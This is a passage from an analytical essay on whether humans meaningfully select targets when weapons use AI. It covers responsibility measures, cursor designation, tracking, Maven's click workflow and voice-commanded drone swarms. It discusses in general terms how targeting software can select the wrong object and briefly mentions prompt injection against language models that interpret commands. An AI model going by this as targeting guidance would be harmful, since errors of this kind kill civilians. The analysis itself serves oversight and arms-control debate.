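The researchers calculated each student's share from the choices in the last 50 of 100 trials with each system. They also asked the students to rate from 1 to 7 how much they felt they had contributed.

| Student's own ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
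| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The large miss is in the second row. Students with the hard task should have left nearly everything to the accurate system, but they overrated their own eyesight and kept overruling it, which made the results worse. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square.

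In a second experiment, 30 other students all did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One was set so strongly to avoid missing defects that it showed red for 80% of the items and was wrong about half of those. The predicted human share was 12% with the ordinary system and 73% with the overcautious one, while the measured shares were 43% and 85%. Felt contribution was also higher with the overcautious system, at 4.2 compared with 2.3.

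Across the six conditions, the measured share correlated at 0.98 with the predictions and at 0.94 with what the students felt. The students therefore had a fairly good sense of how much they were contributing, although their feeling depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their actual share. They were mostly engineering students sorting rectangles, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right, which a drone operator may never find out.

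Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human into the loop does not ensure that the human contributes meaningfully. They repeat an example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in which an operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise a shot every time a light goes on. The operator is in the loop and performs a positive act for each attack, but has no share in the decision.

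### Influence is not judgement

The score seems right for the button-presser but wrong for some other operators. Suppose an operator ignores the screen and tosses a coin for every object. Knowing the software's variables then doesn't help an observer predict the outcome, so H(Z | Y) equals H(Z) and the operator scores 1, the highest possible value. A second operator examines every object carefully, finds that the software is right each time, and agrees with it. This operator scores zero, the same as the person who presses a button when the light comes on.

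The careful operator would presumably have objected to a mistake, but the formula only uses what actually happened. The problem remains when the software makes mistakes. If the software is wrong about 5% of the objects in each group and the operator catches every error, the operator's share is 0.29. An operator who overrules the software at random in 5% of cases also has a share of 0.29, but introduces an error whenever the software was right.

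The measure therefore describes influence. Near-zero influence across hundreds of attacks is a good reason to look into what the approver is doing, because nominal involvement, meaning a human step that is formally required but adds no judgement, would produce that result. By itself it does not prove that the involvement was nominal, and a high score proves even less.

The measure is also an average over many decisions by people and machines whose behaviour stays stable, so it cannot show how much each contributed to a particular attack. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two further scores for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person's own observations. The second rates how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew at the time.

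In their example, a system reports a signal, and on that evidence alone the probability of a signal is 72%. The operator's own observation alone would put it at 1%. Combining the two sources correctly gives 8%, so the operator rejects the report, but the signal turns out to be real. By their scores, the operator supplied 79% of the information and still acted entirely reasonably.

The second score comes much closer to measuring judgement, but to use it on an attack, an investigator would need numbers for the value of destroying a launcher and the harm of a driver's death. It also rates the action rather than the thinking behind it, so a careless operator who happened to act reasonably would get the top score.

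### Whether anyone has to act at the moment of attack

Choosing, approving and vetoing all put a person at the console when the attack happens. Nathan Wood (2026), of the Hamburg University of Technology, denies that meaningful control requires this. He thinks some versions of the demand amount to a disguised ban on autonomous weapons. In his view, a person can control a weapon that nobody can stop or steer after launch, provided someone has set the conditions of its use, limited its deployment and tied that deployment to a definite human decision.

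Wood illustrates this with an office thermostat. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it then switches the heating and cooling without further input from him, but the temperature is still his doing. He then imagines a smarter thermostat that learns how warm he feels and that he can adjust only early in the morning. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, although he is expecting a colleague whom a cold room could make ill. Some philosophers hold that a machine is under meaningful control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons, and this one doesn't. Wood replies that he controlled the thermostat all along and simply failed to think of his colleague.

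On this basis he distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what their users want, from "will-offloading" ones. He argues that a will-extending weapon remains under meaningful human control even when it selects and attacks targets out of contact with any human. He assumes throughout that the people who build and use these systems are trying to obey the law.

The argument is persuasive about responsibility, because a commander who releases a weapon over a busy road cannot blame the weapon if it hits traffic. It is less persuasive about control. The thermostat acts on one room that its owner knows well, and the owner can warm the office if it gets cold, but a commander often cannot know what will drive down the road in the next three hours.

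Even if Wood is right about control, the commander did not necessarily select the target. The weapon still makes the final choice unless only one object can satisfy the limits. Douer and Meyer's measure does not help settle who selected the target, because it counts everything programmed into the weapon as the machine's contribution, including limits that a commander considered for days.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command" as the standard for capable machines. They argue that "control" assumes low autonomy and a human who micromanages. In Australian military doctrine, command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is a narrower authority concerned with carrying out orders. The paper's model is mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. Under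 it, a commander states an operation's purpose, method and desired end state, sets the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to decide the details on the spot.

Armies already treat people this way, and no general picks out each target personally. But mission command relies on trust, shared understanding and a subordinate's sense of what the commander would want. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet a number of its principles. When a human subordinate receives an intent and chooses a target, a person has selected it. If a machine takes the subordinate's place, the commander still supplies the intent, but no human selects the target. "Command" may be a good name for the commander's role, but using it does not show that a human selected the target.

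### A different role for each weapon and use

Wood accepts advance limits in principle, while Sharkey insists on deliberation before every attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, both members of Sharkey's organisation, reject the search for a single rule. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, they start from three purposes of human control: to prevent breaches of the law when the weapon goes wrong, to keep somebody accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. They then ask which of Sharkey's levels of control, slightly reworded, serves these purposes for a given weapon in a given place.

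The answer takes the form of if-then rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the required level. By default, a human must choose the target, at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions:

- Approval, at level 3, may be enough for a planned attack on a target that people chose beforehand. It may also be enough for targets that turn up unexpectedly in a well-structured setting, if a human confirms that no civilians are there.
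- A veto, at level 4, may be enough for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Israel's Iron Dome against incoming rockets.
- Level 5 is never enough.

Features such as loitering over an area, learning from data and operating in a swarm make a weapon less predictable, so they raise the requirement back towards levels 1 and 2. The Harpy would fail both because it loiters and because it attacks without human approval.

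Amoroso and Tamburrini permit the two roles that Sharkey rejects outright, but only where other people or the surroundings already reduce what the operator has to judge. They also reject the Dutch government's argument, which is close to Wood's, that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They find it largely unhelpful for targets that turn up during an operation, and deeply problematic where civilians are present.

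Their exceptions depend on international agreement, and states that cannot agree on one definition may find it just as hard to agree on a list of exceptions. The levels also don't specify how good an approval must be, which is left to training and to software that can explain its proposals. But the scheme does explain why the drone operator's "Go" is so hard to classify. Level 3 may be enough for a launcher from the commander's list. If the software has just found the launcher on a road with civilian traffic, "Go" is not enough, and the operator would have to choose the target from what is on the screen.

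## Pointing at an image with a cursor

An operator choosing a target on a screen usually points at it. This is designation, which means marking one object on the display as the intended target before any order to attack it. The cursor gives the system only a position, such as 812 pixels across and 340 down, and the system has to work out which object that position stands for, even though designation looks like the most exact of Gubrud and Altmann's three acts.

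The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a field test of Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics that lets a small drone finish an attack by itself. The company's test pilot, Janusz, flew an unarmed drone towards a black SUV on a farm road. He slid a square white cursor over the vehicle, and a steadied close-up of it appeared in a corner of the screen. He then chose "pixel lock", a red banner reading "ENGAGE" appeared, and he took his hands off the controller while the drone dived. He resumed control just before impact. He repeated the attack for half an hour, and the driver could not evade the drone.

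In general terms, the steps are these:

1. A sensor makes an image.
2. Software may outline candidates in it.
3. The operator places the cursor and clicks.
4. The system assigns the click to an object.
5. A tracker follows that object from one frame to the next.
6. The weapon receives the result, either as steering corrections or as a set of coordinates.

The operator acts only in step 3. Software can affect which object ends up selected in three other steps. It chooses which objects to outline in step 2, snaps the cursor to one of them in step 4, and has to find the object again in step 5 if the tracker loses it.

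### Which objects get an outline

OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025), which summarises a report in the German newspaper *Bild*, describes attack videos from Ukraine's Azov corps. The interface shows potential targets in green boxes and targets already recognised in purple. When the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the target turns red.

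Whether the software draws a box around an object depends on its training and on the level of confidence its designers require. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes a demonstration by the German firm Lancelot Systems, whose program gives a confidence percentage for each Russian vehicle in a picture. Some vehicles near the front reached 90%, while those further back scored lower. An interface that drew boxes only above 80% could leave a launcher in the background unmarked even though it was in plain view. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told the same outlet that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. Russia has made detection harder by painting zebra stripes on trucks. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) explains that the software may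 not recognise these trucks because the stripes are unlikely to appear in its training data.

Boxes can also appear around things that no one is allowed to attack. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the company ZIR's targeting software recognises tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. Kate Bondar, a CSIS researcher, said in The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that the software could distinguish a tank from a person, but not reliably a soldier from a civilian. The operator has to make that distinction.

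Outlines drawn by the software influence the choice of target most when the operator can click only inside them, because the operator then can't select anything the software has missed. Janusz could move his cursor anywhere. When he turned the drone round and the cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, the software offered to lock on to that too. This makes the weapon dangerous if the operator is careless, but it also means that the software had very little part in choosing the target.

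### Which object the click belongs to

A cursor snaps when software moves a click to a nearby object. Some rule like this is necessary because the video shakes, and a click just outside a lorry's outline would otherwise select a patch of road. But snapping can also select the wrong object. Suppose a launcher and a bus stand side by side, with their centres 30 pixels apart. The operator aims at the launcher, but the click lands 16 pixels from its centre, towards the bus. A system that assigns clicks to the nearest centre will select the bus, whose centre is 14 pixels away.

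Delay causes a similar error. CSIS reports that the signal between a small drone and its pilot can lag by two to three seconds. A vehicle travelling at 36 km/h covers 20 to 30 metres in that time. If the system applies the operator's click to the newest frame, it may select the next vehicle in the column because the launcher has moved on. A better system would apply the same click to the frame the operator was seeing, identify the object there and track it forward to the present.

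Some interfaces show how the software has interpreted the click. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes video of a Russian Lancet attack drone in which the operator first holds a rocket launcher inside a large square frame. A green border then closes around the launcher and the message "target acquired" appears. With a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips one switch, which puts a red square around the target and hands control to the software. A neural network then keeps refining the target's outline. Janusz saw his close-up before he chose pixel lock, so he could have moved the cursor if it had shown the wrong vehicle. The Fourth Law's pilot sees the final square only as the software takes over, and has to notice and correct any mistake during the attack.

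### What the tracker finds again

Early versions of Underdog could take control of a drone 400 metres from its target. By the summer of 2025 the distance was 2,000 metres. A drone flying at 72 km/h covers 400 metres in 20 seconds and 2,000 metres in 100 seconds, so the tracker has to keep tracking the target the operator selected for five times as long.

The target also looks much smaller at the moment of choice. Through a camera with a 90-degree field of view and 1,280 pixels across, a vehicle six metres long is about 10 pixels wide at 400 metres and only 2 at 2,000. One programmer interviewed by Euromaidan Press warned that detection becomes much less reliable when a target is only a few pixels wide. An enlarged window helps only if the camera has recorded enough detail, because otherwise it just makes the pixels bigger.

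A simple tracker looks for the same pattern of pixels in each new frame, so it fails if the vehicle drives into shadow and the pattern changes. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told The Kyiv Independent that his software recognises the target itself as it passes through shadows or behind a line of trees. He cited one brigade's preliminary results, in which the share of drones that hit their targets rose from 20% to 80%. Recognition makes the tracker less likely to lose the vehicle, but each time the vehicle is hidden and a vehicle reappears, the software has to judge whether it is the same one.

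The pilot can correct a mistake only while the link lasts, and these modules were built mainly because jamming breaks the link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes drones that store an image of the target and can home in on it after losing contact with their operators. Such a drone continues towards whatever the tracker is following, even if that is no longer the vehicle the operator marked.

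### Clicks that are hard to classify

Operators of the P1-Sun Long, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, select a target by clicking on a box the software has already drawn, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons*. They fly the drone to where they expect Russian Shahed attack drones, it detects a Shahed before they do, and they click on the rectangle. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes a similar design with a button. The system highlights a target up to 2 km away, and the operator confirms it by eye and presses "Intercept". The operators decide where to hunt and whether to attack, but the software finds the object, so they approve a target by designating it. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ioana Puscas (2022) would not call such a system autonomous, since a human can decide whether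 to engage what the machine presents.

A lone box is more of a problem over a road than in the sky. An operator who can also see seven vehicles without boxes, and can click on any of them, is choosing among eight when they click on the boxed one. If the interface shows only the box, or accepts no other click, the operator decides only whether to attack the boxed vehicle.

One click can also designate a group. Suppose software has joined six vehicles under one symbol because each is within 50 metres of the next, and the last is a baker's van that happens to be driving behind a convoy. If the operator watched the convoy form up and knew its members before clicking on the symbol, the click picks out a group that a person determined, as the chair of the UN talks required in September 2026. Otherwise the person has determined only that the cluster is to be attacked, and the van is included because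 of a distance setting. Gubrud and Altmann were right to list grouping as a separate function. If the operator has only one missile, the click also doesn't specify which of the six vehicles it will hit, which leaves the final selection to software or chance.

Suppose the operator clicks on a moving launcher, which then passes behind a lorry. The operator chose that particular launcher, whatever happens afterwards. The system may be built to break off the attack, ask the operator again, or search for the launcher. If it searches where the launcher ought to reappear and picks up the lorry by mistake, the drone has made an error, much like a missile whose guidance fails. But if the designers let the drone accept any launcher of the same type, the click on one vehicle becomes permission to attack a category, and the weapon selects the target from it. Janusz's test did not explore this problem,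 because the SUV was alone on the road and the drone never lost sight of it.

A click does the least to determine a target when it is on an icon that represents old intelligence. A launcher symbol on a digital map may mean that a satellite photographed a launcher there at dawn. An operator who clicks on it at noon has determined a place and a report about that place. If a missile flies to the coordinates, it will hit whatever is there when it arrives. If a drone flies out to look for the launcher, it has to find the launcher itself, so how far the human determined the target depends on how specifically the description identifies one vehicle.

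The Kyiv Independent watched a test of this second kind in western Ukraine. A reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car, the practice target, from every angle. A cheap attack drone received the pictures and used its own camera to find the car. Rain blurred the lens and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes, but it eventually reached the car without the operators touching the controls. People had selected one particular car, more exactly than they could have with a map symbol. But the pictures only identify the car, and the situation in which the operators chose it can change before the drone arrives. A car moving at 40 km/h can travel more than 13 km in 20 minutes, and a bus can pull up beside a parked one in much less.

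### When the computer times the release

Military aircraft have long separated pointing from the moment of attack. With the Norden bombsight, which American bombers carried in the Second World War, the bombardier kept the crosshairs on the aiming point while a mechanical computer worked out the flight path and released the bombs. Later fighter-bombers have a mode called the continuously computed release point. The pilot puts a marker on the target, confirms it, and flies along a steering line while holding down the release button. The computer drops the bomb when the aircraft reaches the right point, but only if the pilot is still holding the button.

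The pilot therefore consents by pressing the button, and the computer determines the exact moment of release. Nobody would normally say that the computer selected the target. In 2026 the chair of the UN talks proposed treating control over the moment of engagement as part of selection. This example counts against that proposal, unless "moment" can include the last few seconds of a bombing run. The timing of a release depends on wind, speed and height, and the pilot has no reason to calculate it personally.

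The Fourth Law planned five steps towards full autonomy, the second of which divides the work in the same way for small drones. The pilot marks the target, the software times the drop, and the pilot then flies the drone home. By early 2026 the company had a module for this step, the TFL-2.

But the bomber pilot has to keep holding the button until release, and can withdraw consent by letting go. A drone pilot consents once, by activating pixel lock, then has to act to prevent the attack and may have no way of doing so. Another Ukrainian module, the VGI-9, lets the pilot nudge the drone during its final approach, for example towards the thinner armour of a tank, but only if the link survives.

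### Three clicks in the Maven Smart System

Most operators in the examples so far steered the weapon themselves. In the US Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, the staff using the cursor may be nowhere near the target or the weapon. The system collects satellite images, drone video and other data on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer-vision models label potential targets in this material, and the targets then appear in yellow boxes.

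In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference. According to a news report of the talk reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), he narrowed the potential targets down to one car in a car park and summarised what users do next as "Left click, right click, left click."

The transcript in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* shows that the three clicks Stanley described move a detection into the targeting workflow, before anyone orders a strike. In the demonstration, the user right-clicks on a detected vehicle and gets a menu option to "nominate" it to a target board. The vehicle becomes a card on the board and passes through columns for planning, pairing with a weapon, execution and damage assessment. The software proposes which aircraft or vehicle should attack, using weights that commanders can set for time, distance,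 fuel and munitions. In the example on screen, the best match was four minutes and 23 seconds from the target. The user then chooses an aircraft or vehicle and orders the strike.

The first person to click on the car designates it and puts it forward, and the order to strike comes later. If that person picked the car out of a full car park for a reason, they chose it from among the candidates, and whoever orders the strike approves that choice. With the same mouse movements, they could instead put forward every yellow box, in which case the selection either has already happened in the vision model or has yet to happen further along the board.

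There can also be fewer later steps. In *Special Report*, a 2026 article for the defence publisher Janes, Tamara Rozouvan wrote that she understood from Palantir representatives that parts of the software can be automated up to the point where a human approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets and passed them on by phone or tablet. A click that used to nominate a target for others to consider could then be the last human act before the attack. The effect of a click therefore depends on how each headquarters has configured the software, which an outsider cannot tell from watching the screen.

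Breaking Defense reported that Stanley credited the system with supporting strikes on 13,000 targets in the 38-day air war against Iran, or more than 340 a day. That figure does not show how many people examined each target or for how long.

### Why the movement is no evidence of thought

One might hope to find signs of care in the click itself, since a slow and exact movement looks more deliberate than a quick one. Fitts's law shows why this fails. The American psychologist Paul Fitts found in 1954 that the time people need to move to a target depends on the ratio of its distance to its width. In the form that researchers on computer interfaces mostly use, the law is

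MT = a + b × log₂(D / W + 1)

MT is the movement time, D the distance to the centre of the object on the screen, and W the object's width along the line of movement. The constants a and b depend on the person and the device, and researchers measure them by experiment. The logarithm gives the difficulty of the movement in bits.

Take a = 0.1 seconds and b = 0.2 seconds per bit, as plausible round numbers for a mouse.

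| What the operator clicks on | Distance | Width | Difficulty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large vehicle | 700 pixels | 100 pixels | 3 bits | 0.7 s |
| A small, distant vehicle | 630 pixels | 10 pixels | 6 bits | 1.3 s |
| The same small vehicle, with a snapping zone around it | 630 pixels | 90 pixels | 3 bits | 0.7 s |

Pointing at the small vehicle takes nearly twice as long as pointing at the large one, although the operator may have thought equally hard, or not at all, about both. Snapping removes the difference because the operator only has to hit the zone. It makes pointing faster but has no bearing on whether the vehicle is a lawful target.

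Maven's three clicks are faster than they sound for the same reason. Suppose the first click takes 0.7 seconds. The right click happens in the same place, so it needs hardly any movement. The menu opens beside the cursor, and reaching an item 60 pixels away and 30 pixels high takes about 0.4 seconds. With these constants, the movements add up to 1.2 seconds, not counting the time to press the buttons or read the menu. Adding clicks therefore makes the act look more elaborate without making anyone think about the target.

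These bits also differ from the bits that described choosing among eight vehicles, because they measure how hard the movement is rather than how much information the choice carries. Hitting a tiny box in the corner of the screen may be a 6-bit movement, but if it is the only box, the choice carries at most 1 bit.

A related law covers the time before the movement begins, which grows with log₂(n) when people respond to one of n familiar signals, so more candidates mean a longer pause. But the law describes quick reactions to signals that each have a set response, so it can't be used to estimate how much time an operator needs to judge whether a vehicle is a military objective. The length of the pause doesn't show how much of it was spent on that judgement either, because the operator may have been examining the launcher or looking for the mouse pointer.

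### What pointing secures

The best argument for the cursor is that it ties a decision to one visible thing. A commander who authorises attacks on rocket launchers in a valley may never see any of them, but an operator who marks one has to look at an image of it and might notice the bus beside it. A cursor that can point anywhere also lets the operator choose something the software has not outlined. If the system stores the frame and the selected point, others can later see what the operator meant to select.

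One attack from the war in Ukraine shows this method at its best. A surveillance drone had found signs that a Russian drone team had moved into warehouses near the village of Borysivka. The pilot, Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, flew a Bumblebee, an attack drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Bober compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa then flicked a switch, and the drone flew on alone, lost its signal and hit the wall. Lipa and Bober had chosen the target using information from outside the Bumblebee, and the software only flew the drone there.

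Pointing at an image identifies the object the operator means, but the reasons for attacking it often have to come from elsewhere. In the same attack, Lipa marked the side of a building because he believed the team was inside, which the picture could not show. The New York Times could not establish whether the strike had harmed any soldiers.

The main objection is that the operator picks from a picture that a machine has already interpreted. Puscas notes that remote operators' sensory connection with a machine passes through its interface. This alone is a weak objection, since binoculars and periscopes also come between a soldier and a target, and nobody thinks they select anything. Plain video with a cursor that can be placed anywhere is fairly close to binoculars. The objection is stronger when the software adds boxes and labels, which draw attention to some objects and away from others,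 and stronger still when it blocks clicks outside the boxes. It is strongest for a map icon, where the operator cannot see the object at all.

Operators also rely more on the software's label as distance increases. When a vehicle is only a couple of pixels wide, the label may be the only thing on the screen that distinguishes a launcher from a lorry, and labels are least reliable at that size. An operator who clicks there has chosen an exact point but is trusting the software to identify what is there.

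## A single spoken command

The word "Go" does not refer to any object, whereas a click at least ties the operator's decision to a point on the screen. Gubrud and Altmann imagined the command being given when there was only one candidate target, so something other than the word had already determined what would be attacked.

A spoken order can name the target, give permission to attack it, and start the attack. "Engage the launcher beside the bridge" does all three. "Fire when ready" gives permission but lets someone else decide when to start. "Go" gives permission and starts the attack, but it doesn't name a target.

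Whether the person who says "Go" has selected the target depends on what happened beforehand. An operator who marked the launcher with a cursor ten seconds earlier selected it then, and "Go" only carries out that choice. If the launcher came from the commander's list or from a box on the screen, "Go" only approves what other people or the software proposed. A recording of the operator's voice would not distinguish these cases, because the command sounds the same in each.

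Orders can be much more specific. Strachan, in *Team Players* (2026), imagines a watch officer who uses three underwater drones, "Bravo Pod", to investigate an intruder labelled "XRAY". The officer recognises its silhouette, and software reports a 98% match with a Chinese underwater vehicle. The officer then orders Bravo Pod to strike XRAY and speaks an authorisation code, which shows that the speaker has authority. "XRAY" identifies the target because it was used for one contact in the earlier orders. The order specifies who should act and against what, but not which of the three drones will blow itself up.

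### From a sound to an attack

The system has to recognise the words, interpret them, work out which object they refer to, read the order back and act on it, and errors can occur at every step.

Engineers usually measure recognition by the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of words the software replaces, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the speaker said. "Drone two, engage the launcher beside the bridge" has eight words. If the software outputs "launchers" for "launcher", the error rate is 12.5%, and the drone may attack every launcher there. If it outputs "engages" for "engage" and "by" for "beside", the rate is 25%, but the meaning is the same. A low word error rate is therefore weak evidence that a spoken weapon command is safe.

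One-word orders are especially easy to mishear because no other words help to correct a mistake. "No" and "Go", for example, differ by a single consonant. Soldiers dealt with this problem on the radio long before computers could recognise speech. An artillery crew takes "repeat" to mean fire again, so anyone who misses a message asks the sender to "say again".

Interpretation turns the words into a command the machine can carry out. "Take the lead truck" could mean attack it, follow it or photograph it. A short list of fixed commands removes most of this ambiguity, but the operator has to memorise it. A language model accepts ordinary speech, but as Strachan warns, such models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, and a slight difference in phrasing could change the meaning. Language models also allow prompt injection, in which an adversary hides instructions in material the model processes.

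The system must then work out which object the words refer to, and it can send the drone to the wrong truck even if it recognized every word correctly. The meaning of "that one" depends on what the operator was looking at or had just mentioned. "The second truck" depends on which end of the column the count starts from, and "the left one" could mean left on the screen or left from the driver's seat.

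A read-back gives the operator a chance to notice such errors, but only if it shows how the system interpreted the order. If the operator says "Engage that one" and the system replies "Engaging that one", the reply repeats the words without showing which truck the system has selected. "White truck, second from the front, forty metres from a bus" would be much better, especially if the truck also flashed on the screen. A bare acknowledgement is even less useful. In Strachan's scene, a drone acknowledges the order to strike and arms its warhead without first stating its target.

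The scene may change after a correct read-back but before the weapon fires. The operator then needs another word to stop the attack, and the software has to recognise that word too. A sensible design would accept "Stop" on weak evidence but "Go" only on strong evidence, because mistaking a cough for "Go" could kill someone, while mistaking it for "Stop" would lose the operator a chance to attack.

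Errors at each step of processing a spoken order add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises the words correctly in 98% of orders, interprets them correctly in 97% and finds the right object in 95%, and that these errors are independent. All three steps then succeed in 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 90%, of orders, so about one order in ten is wrong before the read-back. If operators notice nine out of ten of these mistakes, about one order in 100 reaches the weapon with an error. If automation bias leads them to notice only half, about one in 20 does. A useful trial of voice control would therefore measure how many orders contain an error at any step, and would separate attacks on the wrong object from harmless slips.

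### What a pilot adds to "cleared hot"

Armed forces already start attacks with very short spoken phrases, but the listener is another person. When aircraft attack close to friendly troops, American and allied forces use a specialist called a joint terminal attack controller. A typical attack goes roughly like this:

1. The controller briefs the pilot in a standard nine-line format. The brief includes the target's elevation, description and location, any mark on it, and the position of friendly troops.
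2. The pilot reads back the elevation, the location and any restrictions.
3. If the pilot has to find the target by eye, the controller starts from a large landmark that both can see and works towards the target. The pilot reports "contact" on seeing the landmark and "tally" on seeing the target.
4. As the aircraft begins its run, the controller says "cleared hot", which permits the pilot to release weapons on that pass, or calls "abort".
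5. The pilot releases the weapon or holds it.

Like "Go", "cleared hot" does not name a target. The command can be short because the controller and pilot have already agreed on one. The pilot still takes the last action, and may see a school bus that the controller cannot see, and say so. Controllers can also give a looser clearance, "cleared to engage", which lets the pilot make several attacks within set limits. This leaves more of the choice to the pilot, but a person still makes it.

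A machine can copy parts of this procedure. It can repeat coordinates without error, prompt the operator to specify which truck, and withhold fire if its confidence is too low. But it can withhold fire only for reasons that its designers anticipated or its training covered. A pilot can object because something about the order seems strange, even if nobody has written a rule for it. The pilot also knows what the attack is for. Under Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, commanders must ensure that everyone understands the problem they have to solve, and subordinates have a duty to use disciplined initiative. If a machine replaces the pilot, one fewer person judges the target, and the operator who says "Go" has to take more of the responsibility for it.

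Human listeners are not always a good safeguard, though. In Afghanistan in December 2001, an American controller changed the battery in a GPS receiver, which then displayed the controller's own position instead of the target's. The controller sent those coordinates to a bomber, and the bomb killed three American soldiers. Even a perfect readback by the pilot would not have revealed the mistake. Conversation can also spread a false belief. In Iraq in March 2003, two American A-10 pilots asked whether there were friendly forces in the area, and a controller told them there were none. The pilots mistook the orange recognition panels on a British convoy for rockets and attacked it, killing a soldier. A machine that compared coordinates with the known positions of friendly troops might have prevented the accident in Afghanistan, so the best listener may be a pilot with such a machine.

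### Why a Typhoon pilot cannot call for a bomb

The Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft from Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain, lets its pilot control some functions by voice. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Under the Eurofighter’s Hood*, the system has a vocabulary of about 200 words and controls a couple of dozen functions, such as radar modes, radio frequencies and target selection. "Anything you do on a computer with a mouse you can do orally," one pilot told the magazine. But pilots cannot use it to lower the wheels, drop bombs or call up the gun. In June 2001, SAE's *Eurofighter Ergonomics* reported that under BAE Systems' plans, voice was unlikely to control safety-critical systems or weapons release.

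The Typhoon's designers therefore let pilots use speech to help pick the target but not to release the weapon, which is almost the opposite of the role speech has in "Go".

The magazine explains the restriction only by saying that the voice system stays "non-critical". One likely reason is that a pilot can correct a wrong radio frequency in a second but can't call back a bomb. Another is that voice would save the pilot little effort at the moment of release, because the stick and throttle have 12 buttons each, all within reach of the fingers. The manufacturer, Eurofighter, advertises the combination of voice, throttle and stick as a way to carry out critical functions without letting go of the controls or looking down. This is compatible with the restriction, since the combination includes the buttons.

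The Typhoon is in some ways unusually well suited to speech recognition. The vocabulary is small, and before each mission the crew load a recorded template of the pilot's voice so that the system can cope with the accent. The designers still did not let pilots fire weapons by voice. Recognition has improved a great deal since 2001, so this is weaker evidence about current software. But firing a weapon by mistake is still irreversible, which is a good reason to use a switch until voice control is about as reliable.

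### The Pentagon's contest for voice-directed swarms

The Pentagon now wants speech to direct whole groups of drones. In January, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest with up to $100 million in awards, which the unit runs with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The organizers asked for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent, given as speech, text or touch, into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the group's director, wanted people to express effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language rather than click through menus.

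The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month contest in five phases, from software development to real-world tests. The later phases include sharing information about targets and ultimately "launch to termination", the Pentagon's phrase as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a syndicated Bloomberg story.

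OpenAI was a partner in two of the bids that the Pentagon selected. According to two unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. SpaceX and xAI, whose joint bid also succeeded, were reportedly working on the whole project. Anthropic proposed using its Claude model to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, without using AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, according to a person cited by NDTV. The Pentagon did not select that bid. Google's bid succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

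The Decoder reports that several defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translating commands. This would restrict the software, but translation can include part of selecting a target. Suppose a commander says, "Hit the launchers by the bridge," and there are launchers 40, 100 and 300 metres from it. The drones need either a list of objects or a rule they can apply, so some component has to turn "by the bridge" into a distance. If it chooses 50 metres, the drones attack one launcher, and if it chooses 200, they attack two. A company can truthfully say that its software has no authority over targets even though the software's interpretation of "by" determines whether the second launcher is a target. The commander could prevent this by marking the launchers on a map or checking a list of targets before the drones act.

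The person familiar with Anthropic's bid also said that the company did not think the work would cross its red line on fully autonomous weapons, since a human could monitor the system and stop it if necessary. That resembles a veto, and under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if a human has a veto.

No winner of the contest had been announced by 19 November 2026, ten months after its launch. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department said that day it would publish the results when the contest was complete. The announcement described software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, but did not mention voice. Neither this announcement nor the January one gave a figure for how often such software misinterprets an order.

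### When the word does not settle the target

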